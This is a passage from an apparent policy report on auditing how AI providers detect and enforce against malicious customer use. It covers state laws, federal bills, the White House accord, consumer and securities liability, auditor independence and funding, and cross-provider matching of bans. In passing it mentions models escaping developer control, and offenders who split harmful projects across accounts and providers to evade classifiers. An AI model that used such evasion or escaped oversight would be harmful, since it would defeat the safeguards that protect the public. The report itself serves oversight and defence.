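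Both laws also limit "catastrophic" to extreme events. In California, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. New York's definition is similar, and Schwab notes that it excludes large-scale fraud and disinformation. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, so a failure like OpenAI's with her second account falls far below the threshold. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, treats an incident as serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death.

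Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

How much the Illinois audits reveal about malicious use will probably depend on what each company has promised. If auditors test each company against its own safety framework, a company that promises to monitor for weapons misuse will have to produce evidence that it does. As with voluntary compliance reviews, auditors would not check how the company handles any misuse that its framework omits. Even so, a provider that has to open its records on one kind of misuse will find it harder to argue that outsiders can't safely examine its records on others.

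Schwab wants New York to require four kinds of assessment. Assessors would check whether a company follows its framework, repeat its tests of what the model can do, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework is good enough. The attacks on safeguards come closest to testing malicious-use monitoring, but even they could cover only the classifier and not account bans. Schwab would also prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep findings from the regulator. This small change to the law would have a large effect because the regulator needs the findings to act on them.

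### Proposals in Washington and Ottawa

Congress is considering three major proposals for frontier AI, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the publication Transformer, explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

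The third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is the most relevant because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator at OpenAI could follow a flag from the classifier to the reviewer and see what happened next. But the bill's liability clause covers a model's *unintended* actions against third parties, which suggests that its drafters had malfunctioning models in mind rather than customers who use models for crime. The evaluators' access would be of little use here unless the bill also had them examine how companies enforce their rules against users. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed.

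Government evaluators would raise a privacy problem that private auditors largely avoid. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, and a federal employee who reads users' conversations to check a classifier may come across evidence of unrelated crimes. Users could reasonably see the audit as a way to search their conversations without a warrant. Congress could limit this risk by letting evaluators read only sampled files and forbidding them to share what they read except in an emergency.

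Representatives Obernolte and Trahan put forward an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, in June (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that it would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws. The three current proposals would all leave stronger state laws in place, so Illinois could keep its audits if one of them passed.

For now, federal checks depend on companies' consent. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes a June order under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to share early versions of their models with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. These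 tests may show that a model can help a hacker, which helps the provider know what to watch for, but like other pre-release tests they don't check the provider's enforcement against misuse.

Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting AI models and would share the details only with selected companies. Secrecy makes sense for test questions about weapons but less sense for the rules of the process, because the public would need those rules to know what a company had passed.

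Canada had no general AI law when the Tumbler Ridge shooting happened. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the federal minister relied largely on OpenAI's cooperation to see its protocols. British Columbia has asked for national standards on when a company must report a user to the police. Such a standard would give verifiers a common rule to test against, which no country has yet provided. The law would also have to give verifiers access to the cases that staff decided not to report.

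### The White House agreement

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

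- Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
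- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it "morally binding". It states that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

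The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, which had adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments that the White House published that evening:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
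|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract. Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) confirms that the accord remains nonbinding, so companies can withdraw without penalty. Oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls that the auditor will assess. An auditor who starts early could help make the standards testable,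 but would then be judging controls that it had helped to design.

The published commitments do not mention malicious use by customers. They cover "model safety", and the accord covers what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The accord could still cover some of the monitoring, because a control against biological risks during deployment would normally include the classifiers that flag customers who ask about dangerous pathogens. An auditor could therefore test those classifiers under a plain reading of the text. Bans, returning users, police referrals, fraud and influence operations are much harder to include.

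Another gap is that Microsoft and Amazon, which both sell access to AI models, did not sign. Amazon operates the safeguards for some business customers who use Claude through its cloud, so even a thorough audit of Anthropic could miss how Amazon handles those customers' alerts. Nvidia signed, but it mainly sells chips and sees much less of what people do with chatbots.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not specifying who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai also warns that customers may read too much into an audit with a narrow scope. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who do less. Both writers work in the auditing business and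 would gain from stricter requirements, but the point about scope is right. Companies could easily address it by publishing what their auditors will examine, including whether that covers flagged accounts and bans, when they announce the audit contract.

Some of the safety pledges that seven companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 were similarly vague. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that these pledges called for third-party oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. A hiring deadline, more than three years later, is small but real progress.

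Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can therefore decline outside testing without breaking the agreement if it decides that testing is inappropriate. The alerts could still help providers recognize an operation that uses more than one company's model.

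### Punishing false claims about monitoring

A provider with no duty to be audited can still break the law by making false claims about its monitoring. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a provider advertised that it catches 95% of fraudsters, the FTC could ask what evidence it had, without having to prove the figure wrong. A test on a prepared set of examples would probably not be enough evidence.

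The FTC has used these powers against exaggerated claims for detection software. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of overstating how reliably they found weapons, and the settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which claimed 98% accuracy for its tool for recognizing AI-written text, though independent testing had found 53% on general text. A chatbot provider's claim about its classifiers is similar, but customers can't test those classifiers on their own as they can a text detector.

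An FTC settlement can also require outside assessments. A 2012 privacy settlement required Facebook to hire an assessor to review its privacy program every two years for twenty years. Yet PwC, the accounting firm, found the program effective in a review covering 2015 to 2017, when Facebook learned that a researcher had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A similar order against an AI provider would need to specify what the assessor must test, or it could produce a similarly uncritical report.

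The FTC can demand information without accusing anyone. In September 2025, as part of an inquiry into harm to children and teenagers, it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they run companion chatbots and how they monitor and enforce compliance with their own rules. The same power would let the FTC ask how many banned users return, although it would have to keep trade secrets out of any public report.

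Securities law protects investors instead of customers. A company that knowingly or recklessly misleads them about something important can face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and from shareholders. The rules are stricter when a company registers shares for sale to the public, because investors generally don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false and exaggerated claims about their use of AI. Such exaggeration is easier to prove than a failure to catch criminals.

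The SEC's case against the software company SolarWinds is a closer parallel. A page on SolarWinds' website claimed strong security practices, such as controls on passwords and access, which the SEC said the company didn't follow. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims about that page continue. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before any court decided whether the page was fraudulent. The ruling still suggests that a specific description of safeguards can create liability, even on a page written for customers. Courts usually treat general statements, such as a commitment to safety, as too vague to mislead anyone.

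The most direct rule is in California's SB 53, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, or whether the company follows its safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a company said that staff reviewed every biological-weapons flag within a day, and its logs showed otherwise, it could be liable unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The law wouldn't cover the same false claim about romance scams. New York's attorney general will also be able to sue over false statements once the RAISE Act applies.

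No regulator or court is publicly known to have penalized an AI provider for a false claim about how it catches malicious users. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disagreed with the group's interpretation of the framework's wording. The dispute concerned how the model might behave, not how customers might.

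Liability encourages providers to be accurate, but it can also make them vague, because publishing a figure for the share of malicious use they detect carries a legal risk that promising "robust monitoring" avoids. Regulators could reduce that disadvantage by accepting an honest estimate with a stated margin of error, even if it later proves wrong. They would still need someone to tell them when a figure was false, and at present that is most likely to be an employee. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk, but not someone who reports only that nobody is reviewing the fraud queue.

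## Who should appoint, pay and supervise the verifier?

Under Illinois's new audit law, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was written before the governor signed the law. The payment can't depend on the result, and neither side may have any other financial interest in the other. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have demonstrated competence. These rules are sensible, but an auditor who wants to be rehired next year still has a reason to be lenient.

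*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing how the parts of an AI system fit together. It found that over half of the documents did not specify who would do the auditing, and that most of the audits had no external, independent auditor.

### Public or private?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. It divides each audit into designing the checks, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises the auditors.

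Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where an industry could badly harm outsiders, risks were uncertain, evidence was sensitive, or claims were expensive to verify. They also did more where a few companies dominated, because a public body can handle a small number of audits. Where less is at stake, Stein and colleagues give more weight to efficiency, which favors whoever already has the staff, skills and access. For AI, they want public bodies directly involved in the most critical model tests, and private firms auditing governance and security under public oversight.

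Stein and colleagues do not include malicious-use monitoring among their categories, but most of their criteria favor a public verifier for it. Help with a weapon could do enormous harm, nobody knows how much misuse goes undetected, and a few companies provide the strongest models. Their sensitivity criterion is harder to apply because it is based on how governments classify documents, which reflects the damage if a secret reaches the wrong outsider. A conversation about an illness or a protest is sensitive partly because the government itself might read it. This is a good reason to give a public body power over the verification without letting its staff read the conversations.

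The comparison also covers only who does the audits, not how well they work. Federal supervisors examined TD Bank regularly, yet its monitoring had major gaps for years.

Staffing limits every option. Stein and colleagues estimate that in a jurisdiction the size of the US, a public body could need hundreds of employees to carry out some AI audits itself and oversee others. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Large professional firms can supply more people. Anthropic has already arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Consulting firms may hope to sell other services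 to the companies they evaluate, so Kalkar and colleagues would forbid verifiers to sell those companies advice or repairs.

Nonprofits have less reason to chase fees, but many of their staff come from the same social circles as the companies' employees and share their views about which AI risks matter. A verifier with that background might examine the monitoring for biological weapons thoroughly and hardly look at the monitoring for romance scams.

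California has chosen to license verifiers. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must also set procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or misleading audit reports. CIO Dive reports that a companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors. Companies don't have to use a designated organization, and those that do may choose and pay it themselves. A license is some evidence of competence, but it doesn't stop a provider from picking the most lenient license holder.

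A mixed system would suit malicious-use monitoring best. A public body would write the rules and inspect the verifier's work, while cleared private or nonprofit staff read the users' files. Government weapons specialists may be the only people who can judge some biological or nuclear cases. The verifier could send them the technical part of a conversation without the user's identity.

### Who should pay?

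The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors probably never took them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. There was a 20% chance that a separate team would visit without warning to repeat an auditor's measurements, and in the second year auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

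Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false reading of this kind. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring auditors who were more honest. The plants also reduced their pollution. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports that the regulator then began changing its rules.

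The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether assignment, payment or repeat checks mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than a user's intentions. Still, the repeat checks would transfer well, since a second team could reread a random fifth of a verifier's files. The old system already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but that evidently wasn't enough.

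Suppose a firm earns $1 million a year from auditing an AI provider and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 50%, publishing it costs the firm $2 million in expected revenue. Illinois and California have rules that the fee can't depend on the result, but such rules don't remove the incentive to avoid criticizing the provider. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that failed to get a top rating for their securities from one agency could go to another. X similarly replaced an auditor that had criticized it.

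Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a mandatory fund whose administrator chooses the verifier. A company could object to a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not name a replacement. Verifiers would bid for work, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids of adequate quality. The administrator would pay verifiers for completing agreed stages, and would not pay them more for finding more failures. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests that neither the company nor the original verifier could block.

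Public companies in the US already pay compulsory fees to fund the body that oversees their auditors, and drug companies pay them toward the government's review of their products. If nine AI audits cost $2 million each, and retesting and supervision added 50%, the fund would need $27 million a year. If providers shared this in proportion to revenue, one with 1% of the group's revenue would pay $270,000, far less than the $2 million its own audit would cost.

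The fund would need a law and would give its administrator a lot of power. An administrator who wanted good relations with the industry could keep assigning agreeable verifiers. Changing verifiers every year would also waste what the last one had learned, and some of the weaknesses METR found at Anthropic were almost impossible to spot without knowing the company's systems. A fixed term of about three years seems a reasonable compromise, provided the company can't end it early. Kalkar and colleagues work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, so they may benefit from a compulsory market, but the Gujarat results support their main argument.

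A trust is a weaker alternative that needs no new law. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund six years of its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions. Meta can't end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent. This kind of arrangement makes it hard for a company to punish a single decision, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding, so a company could end the whole arrangement by not adding more money.

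Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, who want accurate audits because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. This could work well for harms that lead to insurance claims. It suits chatbot fraud less, because the victim rarely knows which model wrote the message and may have no claim against its provider. Insurers would also have little reason to pay to check whether a provider bans innocent users. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a payment model, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Illinois and California have since passed laws that let the audited company pay.

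### Checking the verifier

Whoever pays, a verifier may have other ties to the company. Brundage and colleagues would prohibit lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and make everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They want public registers of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. An audit firm should also avoid depending on one client for much of its income. In other fields, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of annual fees from one client, but that may be too strict for AI because there are so few large clients.

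Requiring former employees to wait before auditing their old company can exclude people who know its malicious-use monitoring well. Someone who recently left OpenAI's investigations team, for example, knows where its weaknesses are but would be judging former colleagues. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, not as lead auditors. They also want standard contracts that set the auditor's access, independence and right to report, to make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.

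One proposal is an accreditation program with a basic qualification and specialist ones in areas such as cybersecurity. For malicious-use monitoring, the program could add specialties such as fraud and espionage. It could test auditors' skill by mixing known cases into their ordinary work without telling them.

Someone also has to check the verifier's work. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal, inspects the work of firms that audit public companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could accredit auditors, repeat some of their audits and withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues would have it check high-stakes audits, audits that draw credible complaints, and some others at random. The verifier would redo unsupported work at its own expense. Such a body could come under the industry's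 influence. California's agency, for example, must include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that advise it. These engineers can explain what is practical, but they should not be able to outvote the other members.

### A company's own auditors

Many large companies have an internal audit team that checks other departments' work and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes usage monitoring and abuse prevention among the systems such a team could examine at an AI developer. Checking these systems requires fewer scarce AI specialists than testing a model's abilities, and the results stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues favor a chief auditor inside the company who can bring in outside specialists.

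Internal auditors can compare the classifier log with the review queue every week, while an outside verifier may come once a year. But internal auditors work for the company, and its board can ignore them. TD Bank's internal auditors raised concerns about its monitoring long before the bank fixed it.

International auditing standards let an outside auditor use internal auditors' work only after assessing their objectivity, competence and methods, and only if the outside auditor repeats some of that work. A verifier of malicious-use monitoring could follow the same rule. If it rechecked 50 flags that internal audit had passed and found five mishandled, it should stop relying on that work and draw its own sample. It should always check for itself whether the company has hidden records, whether managers overruled a referral, and whether the internal auditors are free to report bad news.

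### Protecting users from the state

A government that controls the verifier could use it to look for particular people in private conversations. To prevent this, the law should forbid the verifier to search for a named user at an official's request, and require it to publish how many such requests it receives. Police who want a conversation would still have to take a legal order to the provider. The verifier could make an exception for an imminent threat to life, but should refer the case through the provider's normal process.

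Political pressure on enforcement would be harder to notice. An official could complain that a provider "misses extremism" when it allows people to organize a lawful protest, and a verifier that depended on the official's budget might start counting those users as missed offenders. Kalkar and colleagues would separate the power to set rules from the power to apply them. Under that principle, the verifier could test only against a published policy and could not invent offenses. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove the supervising body's board members, so that no single government controls the body.

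A verifier can also test directly for political bias by planting pairs of accounts that send the same borderline messages but support opposing parties. Suppose the provider bans only one account in 20 of the pairs, and in 16 of those it bans the account that supports the opposition. If enforcement were fair, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur in only about one in 85 such tests.

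### A voice for banned users

Wrongly banned users have little influence in most of these proposals. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator for disputes between verifiers and companies, but no equivalent for users. The EU's Digital Services Act is a better model because it lets users of online platforms challenge a suspension before a certified dispute body outside the company. AI providers could fund a similar service. The supervising body should also have a users' advocate who can ask the verifier to examine a pattern of complaints, such as bans of people who write in a particular language. The advocate could also represent people who may not know that a provider has reported them to the police.

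### Offenders who use several providers

Separate audits can make the whole industry look more effective than it is. If three providers each independently catch 60% of offenders, only 22% of the offenders who use all three lose every account. The rest can continue with at least one provider, even though every provider can truthfully report 60% recall. Offenders can also split a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Brundage and colleagues note that researchers demonstrated this across several accounts and that it later appeared in real misuse.

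The supervising body is well placed to compare bans across providers. Each provider could scramble the phone numbers or payment details of the users it bans, using a secret key that the providers share but the supervising body doesn't have. The body could then match the lists without learning who the users are. If one provider banned 1,000 fraudsters, 300 of whom also had accounts with a competitor, and the competitor had banned 120 of those 300, then the competitor caught 40% of that group. Offenders who use new details each time would not match, so the figure would cover only those careless enough to reuse them.

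These matches should be used to measure enforcement, not to ban people automatically, because one provider's mistake could then lock an innocent user out of every major model. The body could also order a planted test that splits one project across several providers, to see whether any of them recognizes its part of the project or shares a warning.

### After a bad finding

Kalkar and colleagues want the company and the supervising body to receive the full findings, and the public to receive a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. The company could dispute a finding or fix the problem. The verifier would then test any fix and check that it had not broken something else. Unresolved problems would stay on the record. If the company withheld evidence, the verifier could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion instead of giving the company a pass.

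They don't set deadlines for malicious-use monitoring. One possible schedule would be:

| Finding | Who hears first | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff missed an imminent threat to life | The provider's referral team | The same day | The number of such cases, in the next report |
| A classifier or log has stopped working | The chief executive, the board and the supervising body | 72 hours to restore it | Which product lacked monitoring, and for how long |
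| Banned users return easily | The board and the supervising body | 90 days | The test result, but not the method of return |
| Staff often ban innocent users | The board and the users' advocate | 30 days to review similar bans | The error rate and the number of accounts restored |
| A published figure is wrong | The board and the regulator | 30 days | The corrected figure and the reason for the error |

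If a serious weakness remains after the deadline, the verifier should announce that it exists and what kind of misuse it affects, but not how to exploit it. This puts pressure on the company while giving offenders little they can use.

Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that Illinois developers must publish a "high-level summary" of each audit within 30 days. A company could write a flattering summary of a critical report. As a remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor publicly confirm that the summary is fair.

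The verifier should not impose penalties. Employees would be less open with someone who could fine their company, and a verifier that collected fines would have a reason to find violations. Kalkar and colleagues treat the verifier's findings as evidence for regulators and courts, which would decide the consequences. Under a voluntary scheme, the verifier can only publish its findings, refuse to endorse the company's claims, or resign and explain why. Customers and insurers may then react, and consumer-protection authorities can act if the company has made false claims.

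Some laws also reward companies for agreeing to an audit. SB 813 makes an audit under the state's standards relevant, but not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm that an AI system caused. This partly offsets companies' fear that an audit will only help the people suing them. But a provider could commission an audit of its best-run product and present it in a lawsuit about a different product, so courts should consider what the verifier examined before giving the audit any weight.

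### When to look again

There is no agreement yet, as Brundage and colleagues note, on how large a change has to be before an audit conclusion lapses. Leading companies release a new model about every two months on average, so a full audit after each release would mean six a year. A quick repeat of the planted tests would be enough for most releases. These events should trigger a larger review:

- The provider replaces a classifier, or changes a threshold enough to raise or lower the number of flags by a quarter.
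- It opens a new product, customer group or cloud channel that the last audit did not cover.
- It shortens how long it keeps conversations, or moves them where its own staff can't read them.
- It cuts its review staff substantially or changes its rule for contacting the police.
- A new model gives much more help with a dangerous task than the one the verifier tested.
- A serious crime, a leak or an employee's complaint suggests that monitoring failed.

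The provider should report most of these changes in advance. Automated checks can catch some that it forgets to report, for example by detecting a sudden fall in flags while traffic stays level. Such a fall might only mean that offenders have left, so the verifier should investigate before withdrawing its conclusion. Every conclusion should also expire after a year, since offenders can find new methods even if the provider changes nothing.

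### Two complete designs

The first design below needs only a willing provider, and the second needs a law.

| | Voluntary design | Statutory design |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Trustees whom the provider can't dismiss choose a verifier for three years | The fund's administrator assigns an accredited verifier for three years |
| Payment | The provider puts three years' money into a trust | All large providers pay a compulsory levy |
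| Access | A published contract, covering consumer accounts first | A legal right to records, staff and systems |
| Who reads conversations | Cleared nonprofit or private staff | The same, with government staff excluded |
| Supervision | A second team rereads a fifth of the files | A public oversight body inspects audits and compares providers |
| Users' interests | An advocate among the trustees | An advocate with legal powers and an outside appeals body |
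| After a bad finding | Publication and retesting | Publication, retesting, and fines that a regulator or court imposes |
| First results | Within a year | Probably 2029 or later |

The voluntary design could begin with one provider, one product and a few kinds of misuse. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs $1 million or more, so three years would cost at least $3 million, plus the cost of the second team. Six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, who could take on this work if their contracts covered it. A pilot would show how long the reviews take and how often experts disagree, which lawmakers would need to know before setting standards.

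The provider would still choose the first trustees and decide whether to continue after three years. The design would not cover companies that refuse to take part, and these may well have the weakest monitoring. It would also miss offenders who spread their work across providers, and it could not force anyone to fix a problem.

The statutory design addresses those weaknesses, but slowly. Illinois signed its law in July 2026 and audits do not start until 2028, even though the state does not have to create a fund or a supervising body. A statute could also lock in poor definitions for years, and a later government could amend it to gain access to conversations. Splitting power between several bodies would make such an amendment harder, though a determined legislature could still pass one.

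Even in a well-run statutory system, auditors could not read conversations that a provider never stored, and their samples would leave some uncertainty about rare offenders such as spies. They would have no authority over a foreign provider that doesn't operate in the country. Offenders who lost their accounts could move to such a provider or download a model, and the audits would not show how many had done so.
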